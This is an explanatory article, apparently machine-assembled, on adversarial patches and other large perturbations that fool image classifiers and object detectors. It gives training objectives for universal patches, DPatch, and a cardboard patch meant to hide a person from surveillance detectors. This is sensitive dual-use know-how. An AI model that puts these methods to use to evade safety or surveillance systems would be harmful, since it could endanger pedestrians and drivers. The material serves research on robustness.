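# Adversarial patches and large natural-looking perturbations: evasion attacks beyond small norm bounds

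## What does a small-perturbation limit leave out?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "stop sign". It receives the picture as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all, which are conveniently scaled to lie between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) represents the classifier as a function C(x) that assigns one of L classes to every such list of numbers x. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a probability for each class and return the most probable one. Engineers train them on labelled images by adjusting the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower the loss, a measure of error that grows as the probability the network gives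 the correct label shrinks.

Training adjusts a model's parameters using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. Anyone who can compute this for the parameters can also compute it for the pixels, so an attacker can leave the parameters alone and change the picture to raise the loss. The result is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err. Using one against a finished model is an evasion attack. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), separates evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself.

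Spam filters faced evasion attacks by 2004, but researchers were surprised in 2013 by how small a change could fool a deep network. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reprints an early example in which AlexNet, a well-known image network, labels a dog as an ostrich after a change so faint that the printed version has to exaggerate it. Following that finding, most later work assumed that the attacker receives a picture and may change every pixel, but only slightly. This assumption leaves out other things attackers can do outside the laboratory, such as leaving a printed sticker in the scene.

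### Threat models

A claim that a model resists attack means little without a threat model, which is a statement of the attacks the claim covers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the model and its parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has neither, and can at most submit images and read the outputs, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it carries over. Carlini and colleagues want defences tested in the white-box setting, because a designer cannot count on keeping the method secret. They also want defences tested against adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge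 of the particular defence, and they put very little value on a defence that has faced only off-the-shelf attacks.

An attacker's capabilities are the changes they may make, and a defence's claim covers only the changes its designers specify. If they claim resistance to changes up to a certain total size, an attacker who exceeds that size learns something useful about the model but does not disprove the claim. For the same reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models. The success rates of a patch that degrades a robot's performance and a hidden trigger planted during training measure different risks, even if both are 80%.

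### Measuring the size of a change

In most of the literature the capability is a limit on a norm. Write δ for the difference between the altered picture and the original, a list of d = 150,528 numbers for the image above. The general formula is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and three cases matter here.

- L0 counts the values that differ, whatever the amount. (It is not strictly a norm, and some authors count pixels instead of colour values.)
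- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: square the changes, add them up, take the root. It can stay small when many values change slightly.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

A limit ε on a norm of the perturbation defines a ball around the original image, the set of all images within that distance. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers write L-infinity limits as fractions of 255. Under a limit of 4/255, no value may change by more than 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the norm and the radius as parts of the robustness specification, and a claim of robustness is incomplete without them.

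It also explains why such faint changes work at all. Close to the original picture, the loss behaves roughly like a linear function with gradient g. The most an attacker can then add under an L-infinity limit is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

that is, ε times the sum of the absolute values of all 150,528 gradient entries. Each pixel contributes next to nothing. The sum can still exceed the margin by which the correct class was winning.

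### Projected gradient descent

Real networks are not linear, so attackers take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard for L-infinity limits is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

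Here L is the loss, θ the parameters, y the correct label, α the step size and B the ball of allowed pictures. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every value moves up or down by exactly α. The symbol Π is the projection, which returns the nearest allowed picture. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, write it for any allowed set as

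$$\Pi_B(w) = \arg\min_{z\in B}\|w-z\|_2^2$$

If a value starts at 0.500, with a limit of 4/255 (about 0.016) and steps of 1/255, and the gradient keeps pointing upward, four steps bring it to 0.516. A fifth would bring it to 0.520, so the projection returns it to 0.516. Projection onto an L-infinity ball clips each value in this way, while projection onto an L2 ball shrinks δ until its length is ε. The attacker also keeps every value between 0 and 1, and usually starts from a random point in the ball.

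Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence for their conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allow that PGD may miss isolated points with higher loss.

### Adversarial training, tests and proofs

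The same group used PGD as a training tool. Adversarial training replaces each training picture with an attacked version and teaches the model the correct label for it, so that training minimises the worst loss in the ball:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where S is the set of allowed changes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255, their 2017 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Against a single gradient step it kept 56.1%, against seven PGD steps 50.0%, and against twenty steps 45.8%. A wide network of the same type reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training, so the protection had a price in everyday accuracy.

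Those figures fall only because the attack improved; the network and the perturbation limit stayed the same. Each figure measures empirical robustness, which *MixTrain* (2018) defines as the percentage of test samples that withstand known attacks such as PGD. This percentage can overstate the network's true robustness but not understate it, because a stronger attack may succeed on more samples. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 published defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported.

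A certificate avoids that problem because it is a proof that the model's prediction is the same for every picture in a stated set around the input, so no attack inside the set can change it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that also have such a proof. The true share of images that survive every allowed attack lies between the certified figure and the empirical one. A certificate for an L2 ball does not cover pictures outside the ball.

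### Why the small limit became the standard

Changing an image counts as an attack only if the correct label stays the same. If someone paints over a picture of a cat until it looks like a dog, a classifier that returns "dog" is correct. Small limits let researchers assume that the label has not changed without having anyone look at the picture, and Carlini and colleagues give this assumption as the reason for defining attacks by small perturbations. The assumption fails when the limit grows. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could get right. They use this to criticise an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, a result that showed its test attack was weak.

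Researchers also used norm balls because they were convenient. PGD projects the perturbed input back into the allowed set after every step. For L-infinity and L2 balls this projection is a one-line formula, but for other sets it can be a separate optimisation problem. The balls also suit proofs, because they have a short, exact description that a prover can propagate through a network layer by layer. In 2019 Wong and colleagues noted that some certification methods could in principle handle other sets, but that researchers had trained and tested them only on L-infinity and L2 balls, largely, they suspected, for lack of alternatives.

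Researchers don't generally claim that the norms match human sight. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which built strong attacks for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms, says that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited, but they argue that it is worth solving first because a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

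That argument works for an attacker who can do everything the small-norm attacker can and more. It is weaker for an attacker with a sticker, who cannot change the pixels outside it. A network might be fragile to faint noise spread over the whole picture and still hold up reasonably well against a change confined to one corner. Resistance to small perturbations clearly does not imply resistance to larger ones.

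### A patch in numbers

Suppose the attacker covers a square of 50 by 50 pixels in the 224 by 224 image. That is 2,500 of 50,176 pixels, or 5%. Suppose further that each of the 7,500 colour values in the square changes by 0.5. The L2 size of the change is

$$0.5\times\sqrt{7500}\approx 43.3$$

Now compare an attacker with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 who uses all of it, on every value in the picture. The inequality ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞, which *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses to carry results from one norm to another, caps the L2 size at

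$$\sqrt{150528}\times\tfrac{4}{255}\approx 6.1$$

The patch is seven times larger than that cap, and its L-infinity size of 0.5 is 32 times the limit. Yet it leaves 95% of the picture unchanged, and a person can easily tell what the picture shows.

Raising the limit until the patch fits does not help much. An L2 ball of radius 43.3 also contains every image made by changing all 150,528 values by 0.11, or 28 steps out of 255, which is heavy noise over the entire image. A model robust within that limit would have to withstand this noise as well as the patch. L0 fits better, since the patch changes only 7,500 values, but an L0 limit of 7,500 lets the attacker scatter those changes anywhere in the image, which allows many more perturbations than a single square patch does.

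### Attackers who ignore the limit

The adversarial patch is the best-known attack outside the small-perturbation limit. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that changes be subtle and let the attacker replace a confined region of the scene. They reasoned that many systems run with no person checking the input, and that a person who does see the patch may take it for art.

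An attacker can also move brightness from pixel to pixel, with the change measured by the amount moved times the distance it moves (the Wasserstein distance). Such changes matter because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, people barely notice when a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, but for most pictures the shift is large in every Lp norm. Where a black area meets a white one, the values along the edge change by 1.0, the full range of a pixel.

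Unrestricted adversarial examples depart furthest from the small-perturbation limit. The attacker may change or even replace the whole image, as long as the result looks natural and a person would still give it the same label.

| Attack | What the attacker may change | What stays fixed | Would a person notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-norm perturbation | Every value, within a small limit | The picture as a whole, to within the limit | Usually not |
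| Patch | Any value inside one confined region, by any amount | Everything outside the region | Yes, though perhaps without seeing an attack in it |
| Moved brightness | Where the brightness sits, within a budget of amount times distance | Total brightness | Hardly, if the budget is small |
| Natural-looking change | Anything, up to the whole picture | The label a person would give | Perhaps, with the original alongside; the picture alone raises no suspicion |

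Researchers have long disagreed about whether real attackers need to be subtle. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by how much freedom they have, from those whose changes must be undetectable to those who may submit any input at all. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to meet the strictest condition and found none. For example, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less visible attack may go unnoticed for longer or be easier to deny, but neither advantage makes subtlety a strict requirement.

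Limited field evidence also supports this. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passed 4,600 uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of gradient methods. Because the sample includes only cases the detector was unsure about, it excludes any attack that the detector confidently classified as legitimate.

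Akhtar and colleagues define adversarial examples broadly enough to include all of these attacks. Instead of limiting the norm of δ, they require only that the altered image belong to the set of images that people would accept as clean, or as deserving the original label. This matches what people generally mean by an adversarial example, but it can't be used in a proof because nobody can write that set down. Patches and moved brightness also allow changes far outside any small Lp ball, but a patch is limited to a region of known size and moved brightness to a budget of amount times distance. These limits are exact, so a proof can cover every change they allow.

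## How can one sticker control what an image classifier reports?

Projected gradient descent computes a separate change for each image, so the attacker needs the image first. Someone who plans to leave a sticker on a table doesn't have that image, because they don't know what else will be on the table, where the camera will be or how the light will fall. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by computing a single patch in advance that works in most scenes. Other people could then download and print the patch without access to the model.

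### Training a patch for any scene

The method starts with an operator, A(p, x, l, t), that pastes a patch p into an image x at location l after transforming the patch by t, such as a rotation or a change of size. The transformed patch replaces the pixels it covers, and the rest of x stays the same.

The attacker chooses a target label ŷ, which was "toaster" in the best-known case, and looks for the patch

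$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\,t\sim T,\,l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here Pr is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label, and 𝔼 is the average over a set of training images X, a range of transformations T and a range of locations L. The attacker can't compute this average over every combination, so they estimate it from samples. At each step they draw some images, paste the current patch into each one at a random place, angle and size, and compute the probability of "toaster" for each. They then adjust the patch's pixels slightly along the gradient and repeat with new samples.

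Because of the logarithm, training focuses mostly on the pictures where the patch is failing. Raising the probability of "toaster" from 1% to 50% in one picture adds 3.9 to the total, while raising it from 50% to 99% adds only 0.7.

The averaging over transformations comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who called it expectation over transformation. Ordinary adversarial images often stop working when someone photographs them from a new angle. Athalye and colleagues looked for an altered image x′ that maximises

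$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(\hat y \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

The first term rewards the target label across all the transformations. The second, with weight λ, penalises the visible distance d between the altered and original images after transformation, as the classifier receives them. They altered 1,000 images and tried each under 1,000 random transformations, and the classifier returned the target label 96.4% of the time on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier returned "rifle" for 82 of the photographs and some other wrong label for 16. They noted that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change.

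Brown and colleagues dropped the second term, since a patch need not resemble anything, and added the average over images. Averaging makes the patch universal, meaning it works on pictures the attacker has never seen. A patch that exploited a detail of one training picture would raise the probability of "toaster" only on that picture, so optimizing the average favors content that raises it against many backgrounds.

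*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) had already described a single pattern of small norm, spread over the whole image, that fooled a network on 85% of images. It attributes this to the network's decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where the label changes. These surfaces face in related directions near different images, so one change can push many images across them. But the pattern alters every pixel, which an attacker cannot easily do to a real scene.

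### What the toaster patch did

Brown and colleagues tested five convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. All five were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. For the white-box ensemble test, they trained one patch on all five networks and averaged its success across them. They also trained and tested a patch on a single network. For the black-box test, they trained a patch on four networks and attacked the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster.

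They tested each patch size on 400 random images, placing the patch at random in each, which is enough to estimate a success rate to within about five percentage points. Because a large patch will sometimes cover the object that gives the picture its label, they also tested a toaster photograph of the same size as a control. The photograph did far worse than the adversarial patches, although it covered just as much of the image and showed a toaster. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019), in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, repeated the comparison with ten randomly chosen target classes, and the patches again beat a pasted photograph of the target.

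Larger patches succeeded more often. With white-box access, the patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the conditions, according to the summary in *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018). *Vax-a-Net* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2020) later reported similar results for the attack on three convolutional networks. Patches covering 10% of the image produced the target label for 88% to 91% of test images, and patches covering 25% did so for 95% to 99%.

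The best-known result is a single demonstration in which Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16 returned "banana" with 97% confidence. They put the printed sticker on the table and photographed it again, and VGG16 returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had trained the sticker on a white-box ensemble that included VGG16, so the demonstration shows that the patch survives printing and photography but does not test it on unfamiliar models.

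Their one test of both together gave a much weaker result. The printed patch worked on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app for phones, only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They thought the drop might be because they had not adjusted the colours for printing. They also advised readers who printed the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

An attacker can also disguise the patch by requiring it to stay close to some innocent picture:

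$$\|p - p_{\text{orig}}\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

A patch can be disguised using the familiar norm limit, with distance measured from a decoy image instead of the original scene. This keeps the patch close to the decoy, but the change to the scene is as large as before. In the experiment, the researchers penalised the patch's L2 distance from a tie-dye pattern and cut the patch into the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patch kept much of its effect, though Karmon and colleagues reported that it had to cover about 35% of the image for a similar success rate.

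### Smaller patches with less freedom

Karmon and colleagues studied how small a patch could be if it did not have to be printed. They attacked Inception v3 with a square of 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the area, and put it near a corner so that it did not cover the main object. They first trained a separate patch for each combination of image, target label and position. The network returned the target label for 91% of the combinations, and any wrong label, including the target, for 98%.

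When Karmon and colleagues moved one of their patches by a single pixel, the original label came back with high confidence, and a patch made for one picture failed on others. They had also let the patches take values outside the range a pixel can hold, which no printer could reproduce.

A second version trained each patch over 100 images and random positions, much as Brown and colleagues had, with a loss that raised the score of the target label and lowered that of the original one. Some of these patches were restricted to legal pixel values. When placed in the bottom right corner of 100 new images, those patches produced the target label 74% of the time and any wrong label 79% of the time. In *Vax-a-Net*, Gittings and colleagues describe LaVAN as needing pixel-perfect placement, which is true only of the first version. A patch covering 2% of the image can work across different images and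 positions. It lacks the toaster sticker's tolerance to changes of angle and size, and Karmon and colleagues did not try to print it.

In Karmon and colleagues' tests, success also depended heavily on the label. Patches for "baseball" worked on almost every kind of picture, while those for "volcano" worked on few, and nearly every patch failed on pictures of academic gowns. The researchers suggest that a small square can imitate a local texture more easily than a large overall shape. Many of their patches look like miniature versions of the target, with fur or eyes. The success rate for one target, such as "toaster", is therefore a poor guide to the rates for others.

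### Why a small area can outweigh the rest

Brown and colleagues attributed their result to how image classification is set up. A photograph may contain several items, but only one label counts as correct, so the network must learn in training to pick out the most salient item. They argued that the patch is much more salient to the network than any real object.

Karmon and colleagues used gradients to test whether the network's false answer depends mainly on the patch. For 2,800 patched images, they computed which pixels they would have to change to bring back the original label or remove the false one, then found the 42 by 42 window where those changes were largest. If the answer depended mainly on the patch, the window should usually overlap it. It did so in at most 5.4% of cases, and in fewer than 1% on most of their measures, while a window placed at random would overlap the patch 2%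 to 3% of the time. They concluded that the patch is often not salient to the network.

That conclusion is probably too strong. A gradient describes the effect of a small further change, not how much each region contributes to the present answer. A patch could supply nearly all the evidence for "toaster" even if small changes to it made little difference. Finding out whether it does requires looking at how the network combines evidence from different parts of the picture.

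ResNet-50 turns a 224 by 224 image into a 7 by 7 grid of positions. Each position holds a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the area of the image around it. The network averages the 49 vectors and computes a score for every label from the average. This last step is linear, so scoring each position separately and then averaging the scores gives the same result. If ten positions each favour "banana" over "toaster" by 2 points and the others are neutral, "banana" leads by 20 points in total. Because the average doesn't limit how much one position can contribute, a patch that influences only five positions can reverse this lead by adding 5 points for "toaster" at each of them.

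A small sticker appears to control a classifier's output partly by affecting much more of the network's internal grid than the share of the image it covers. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images with patches covering 3% of the pixels, and the network misclassified 99.9% of them. They then scored each grid position separately and found that 59.9% of positions gave a wrong label on the original images and 84.4% did on the patched images. The patch could affect so many positions because each one takes input from an area of up to 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole image. Xiang and colleagues also found extremely large scores for the false label at some positions.

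Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, measured the same effect using the lengths of feature vectors. They divided the change that a patch caused at its own position by the average vector length in the unpatched image. In ResNet-50 this ratio rose from 1.05 after the first group of layers to 3.39 after the last. The patch's influence fell quickly with distance, since each position depends most on the centre of its input area. Capping unusually long vectors made the network more accurate under white-box patch attacks.

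Brown and colleagues were right that the patch produces a stronger response than ordinary objects do, but the one-label rule they gave as the reason cannot be the whole explanation. The capped network had the same task and the same single label per picture, yet it resisted patches better, so how a network adds up its evidence also matters.

### Patches against transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each one into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted average of all the others. The weights, known as attention, depend on the tokens, so an attacker who controls one tile can try to change how much weight that tile gets.

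Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared the transformer DeiT-small with a ResNet-50 trained in the same way. They let the attacker replace one tile, 0.5% of the image, with a patch computed for that picture. The patch fooled the transformer on 61.5% of images and the ResNet on 30.6%. With four tiles, the figures were 100% and 87.2%. When they instead corrupted 96 of the 196 tiles with noise, blur and similar faults, the transformer did better, failing on 7.4% of images compared with 18.2% for the ResNet.

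Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. They argue that the transformer can give little weight to a damaged tile, but that an attacker can draw its attention to an adversarial one. When they repeated Karmon's gradient test, the largest gradient was inside the patch for 8.3% of images on the transformer, against 0.17% on the ResNet. This supports their explanation, though for most images the largest gradient was still outside the patch. They also aligned the patch with the tile grid, and a sticker in a real scene would rarely line up that way.

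Later attacks target attention directly. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes several that optimise a patch so that nearly all the other tokens attend to it. It notes that the method depends on every token being able to attend to every other. In deformable attention, each token attends to only a few sampled positions, so one patch can no longer make all the tokens attend to it.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted expectation over transformation to clothing, with random folds in the patch as well as changes of angle, size and lighting. They attacked four transformers that they had trained to tell pictures with a person from pictures without one. The patches made the models miss the person in 40% to 99.97% of cases, depending on the model. These figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the task had only two labels and the patches covered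 30% to 60% of the image, enough to hide much of a person whatever was printed on them. Cools and colleagues present the result as a transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they trained a patch for each target model, so it is much weaker evidence that any one patch carries over than that the method does.

### A prediction about object detectors

Brown and colleagues predicted from their salience explanation that an object detector would report the patch as a toaster and that its output for the rest of the picture would stay the same. A detector lists all the objects it finds, with their positions, so a toaster and a banana can both be correct answers and the patch does not have to outcompete the banana. Brown and colleagues did not test this prediction, and Xiang and colleagues' finding that a patch can alter features well beyond its own area gives some reason to doubt it.

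## How does a patch make an object detector miss or invent objects?

Later patches did far more damage to detectors than Brown and colleagues' account implies. By that account, a car's camera would report an extra toaster by the road but still report the pedestrian. The later patches could do more because of the way a detector builds its list of objects.

### From one label to a list of boxes

A detector returns rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class label and a confidence between 0 and 1. It drops any box whose confidence is below a threshold that the user sets. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) divides detectors into two-stage models, which propose regions that might hold an object and then classify each one, and one-stage models, which do both in a single pass.

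Faster R-CNN is the standard two-stage model, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists it as a leading choice for high-accuracy work. In *Faster R-CNN*, Ren, He and colleagues (2015) give the example of a picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels. Convolutional layers turn the picture into a grid of about 60 by 40 positions. At each position, a small network considers nine candidate boxes, one for each combination of three sizes and three shapes, or roughly 20,000 in total. For each box, it computes an objectness score, which is the probability that the box holds an object of any kind, and four corrections that move and resize the box.

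Many candidates cover the same object, so the detector removes duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the next highest box that remains. The measure of overlap is intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b_0,b_1)=\frac{|b_0\cap b_1|}{|b_0\cup b_1|}$$

Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 10, share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82. Faster R-CNN's limit at this stage is 0.7, so it would delete the box with the lower score. About 2,000 boxes survive. The 300 with the highest scores go to the second stage, which gives each a class or rejects it as background.

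YOLO ("you only look once") is the best-known one-stage family. Its second version, YOLOv2, reduces a picture of 416 by 416 pixels to a grid of 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes in each, or 845 in all. Each box has an objectness score and, assuming it contains an object, a probability for each class. The detector multiplies the two to get the box's final score, so an attacker can erase a box by lowering either number. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, point out that training pushes objectness towards zero on background but adjusts the class probabilities only where there is an object.

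### Goals and measures

A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is present, and a creation attack makes it report one that is absent. An attacker can also leave the bounding box in place but change its label. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes a poster or stickers that make a detector ignore a real stop sign, and inconspicuous stickers that make it report one where there is none.

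Xiang and Mittal consider hiding the most serious of these. A self-driving car will still stop if it mistakes another car for a pedestrian, but not if it detects nothing. They accept that the label matters for traffic signs, but there a second classifier can check the contents of the box, which is impossible when the sign is hidden and has no box.

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, give the usual scoring rules. A predicted box is a true positive (TP) if its label is right and its IoU with the real object's box exceeds a set value, often 0.5. Any other predicted box is a false positive (FP), and a real object that no correct box covers is a false negative (FN). Then

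$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision and recall both change with the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) combines them into one number for each class. The boxes of that class are ranked by confidence, and AP is the average, over every level of recall from 0 to 1, of the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or higher. The mean of AP over all classes is mAP. For a hiding attack, the attack success rate is the share of objects detected without the patch that the detector misses when the patch is present.

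Average precision (AP) can stay high even when a patch makes a detector miss the pedestrian an attacker wants to hide. Suppose a detector is tested on ten street photographs with one pedestrian in each. Without a patch, it finds all ten with confidence above 0.8 and adds no false boxes, so AP is 1. In the tenth photograph the pedestrian is stepping in front of the car, and the attacker places a patch there that cuts the confidence of that box from 0.9 to 0.3. Researchers often compute AP from every box above a tiny threshold such as 0.001, so the box still counts. It now ranks last, but no false box ranks above it, so AP stays at 1. A car that ignores boxes below 0.5 would not brake for this pedestrian. If the patch removes the box entirely, AP falls to 0.9, and in a benchmark with 20 classes mAP falls by only half a percentage point. In both cases, the attack success rate on the targeted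 pedestrian is 100% at the car's 0.5 threshold.

AP can also make a milder attack look severe. Suppose another patch appears in all ten photographs. It hides nobody but adds one false pedestrian to each, with higher confidence than any real one. The ten false boxes rank first, so precision never exceeds 10/20 and AP falls to 0.5, although the detector still finds every pedestrian.

### Why a patch made for classifiers fails

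Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, pasted the toaster patch into a photograph and ran Faster R-CNN on it. The detector still found every object correctly. They attributed the patch's failure to the number of targets, since a classifier gives one answer while Faster R-CNN considers about 20,000 regions.

The number of regions can't be the whole reason, because later patches suppressed nearly all of the detections. The patch's training objective probably matters more. Brown and colleagues trained the toaster patch to make a classifier label the whole image a toaster, and nothing in that training lowered the objectness score of a banana elsewhere on the table.

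One photograph is weak evidence, but a larger test gave a similar result. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on images and videos of stop signs that other researchers had altered with posters and stickers to fool a road-sign classifier. The detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The classifier had received a close crop of each sign, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so the pattern always appeared at nearly the same size and position. A detector has to find its own box and seldom centres it exactly, so the pattern would have to work at many offsets. Lu and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence that a physical pattern could fool a detector.

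Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, attacked Faster R-CNN directly by altering the surface of a stop sign. They took the highest "stop sign" score in each of many video frames and changed the surface to lower the average of those scores. The altered sign also fooled YOLO. A tiny change was enough to fool the detector in a single picture, but a pattern that worked across distances and angles altered the sign heavily. Adding a penalty on the L2 distance from a normal sign changed how the pattern looked but did not make the change any smaller.

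### DPatch: the only object in the picture

Liu and colleagues trained their own patch, DPatch, to be the only thing the detector finds. They used the detector's own training loss, which adds up errors in the positions of boxes and errors in their labels. For each training picture they replaced the true list of objects with a list of one entry: a box exactly where the patch sits, with a label they chose. They then adjusted the patch P to lower the loss:

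$$\hat P_t=\arg\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x,s,P);\,y_t,B_t)\big]$$

A pastes the patch into picture x at position s, y_t is the chosen label, and B_t is the patch's own box. The loss is lowest when the detector reports the patch and treats everything else as background. The paper also describes an untargeted version. The formula for that version raises the loss on the true objects, but the training description uses the same one-entry list with the label set to 0.

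On Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 classes, a 20-by-20-pixel patch with the target label "tv" cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1% to 0.98%. AP is computed separately for each class, so invented televisions could lower only the "tv" score. The other 19 classes also fell to between 0 and about 9%, so the detector must have missed the real objects or ranked them very low. Untargeted patches did similar damage, though the published numbers are inconsistent. The paper's text gives an mAP of 0 for both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, but the scores for individual classes average 2.9% for Faster R-CNN and 3.4% for YOLO.

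The patch's label mattered much more than its size. After the same amount of training, patches labelled "cow" and "tv" left Faster R-CNN below 1%, while "bike" left it at about 25% and "boat" at 33.5%. A "cow" patch of 20 by 20 pixels left it at 0.38%, and one of 80 by 80 left it at 0.29%. Training the "bike" patch at random positions instead of a fixed corner did not make it more effective.

To find out why the attack worked, Liu and colleagues counted where the detectors placed their candidate regions. The patch concentrated YOLO's regions, which had been spread over the whole grid, in the two cells it occupied. Faster R-CNN's regions also shifted towards the patch.

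These results have a serious flaw. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, report that Liu and colleagues never limited the patch to valid colours, so its pixels could take values that no image file can hold and no printer can produce. When Lee and Kolter repeated the method on YOLOv3, a later version of YOLO, the patch cut mAP from 55.4% to 9.2% with unlimited values, but only to 39.6% with valid colours. The valid-colour test also varied the patch's position, size, angle and brightness, so the colour limit may not account for the whole gap. Still, the near-zero scores from Liu and colleagues are probably a poor guide to what a real sticker could do.

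### A patch that hides the person holding it

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, tried to make a cardboard patch, about 40 cm square, that would let someone walk past a camera undetected. People are harder to hide from a detector than stop signs because their clothes, poses and sizes vary and there is no fixed spot for the patch.

They used the detector itself to solve the problem of placement. They ran YOLOv2 on the Inria collection of pedestrian photographs and recorded every box around a person. They pasted the current patch at the centre of each box, with random changes of angle, size, noise, brightness and contrast, and ran the detector again. Then they adjusted the patch's pixels, leaving the network alone, to lower

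$$L=\alpha L_{nps}+\beta L_{tv}+L_{obj}$$

The loss term that hides the person is L_obj, the highest objectness score of any box in the image. Each training step lowers the score of the box most likely to pass the detection threshold. When another box has the highest score, training lowers that one instead.

The other terms help the pattern survive printing and filming. The non-printability score is

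$$L_{nps}=\sum_{p\in P}\ \min_{c\in C}|p-c|$$

where C is a set of colours that a printer can produce. Each pixel adds its distance from the nearest printable colour, so a pattern made only of printable colours scores zero. The total variation, which keeps the pattern smooth, is

$$L_{tv}=\sum_{p\in P}\sqrt{(p-p_{\text{below}})^2+(p-p_{\text{right}})^2}$$

A pixel p that matches its neighbours below and to the right adds nothing to this term, while one that differs from both by 0.5 adds 0.71. Without it, training could produce fine noise, which a camera several metres away would blur. Thys and colleagues set the weights α and β by trial.

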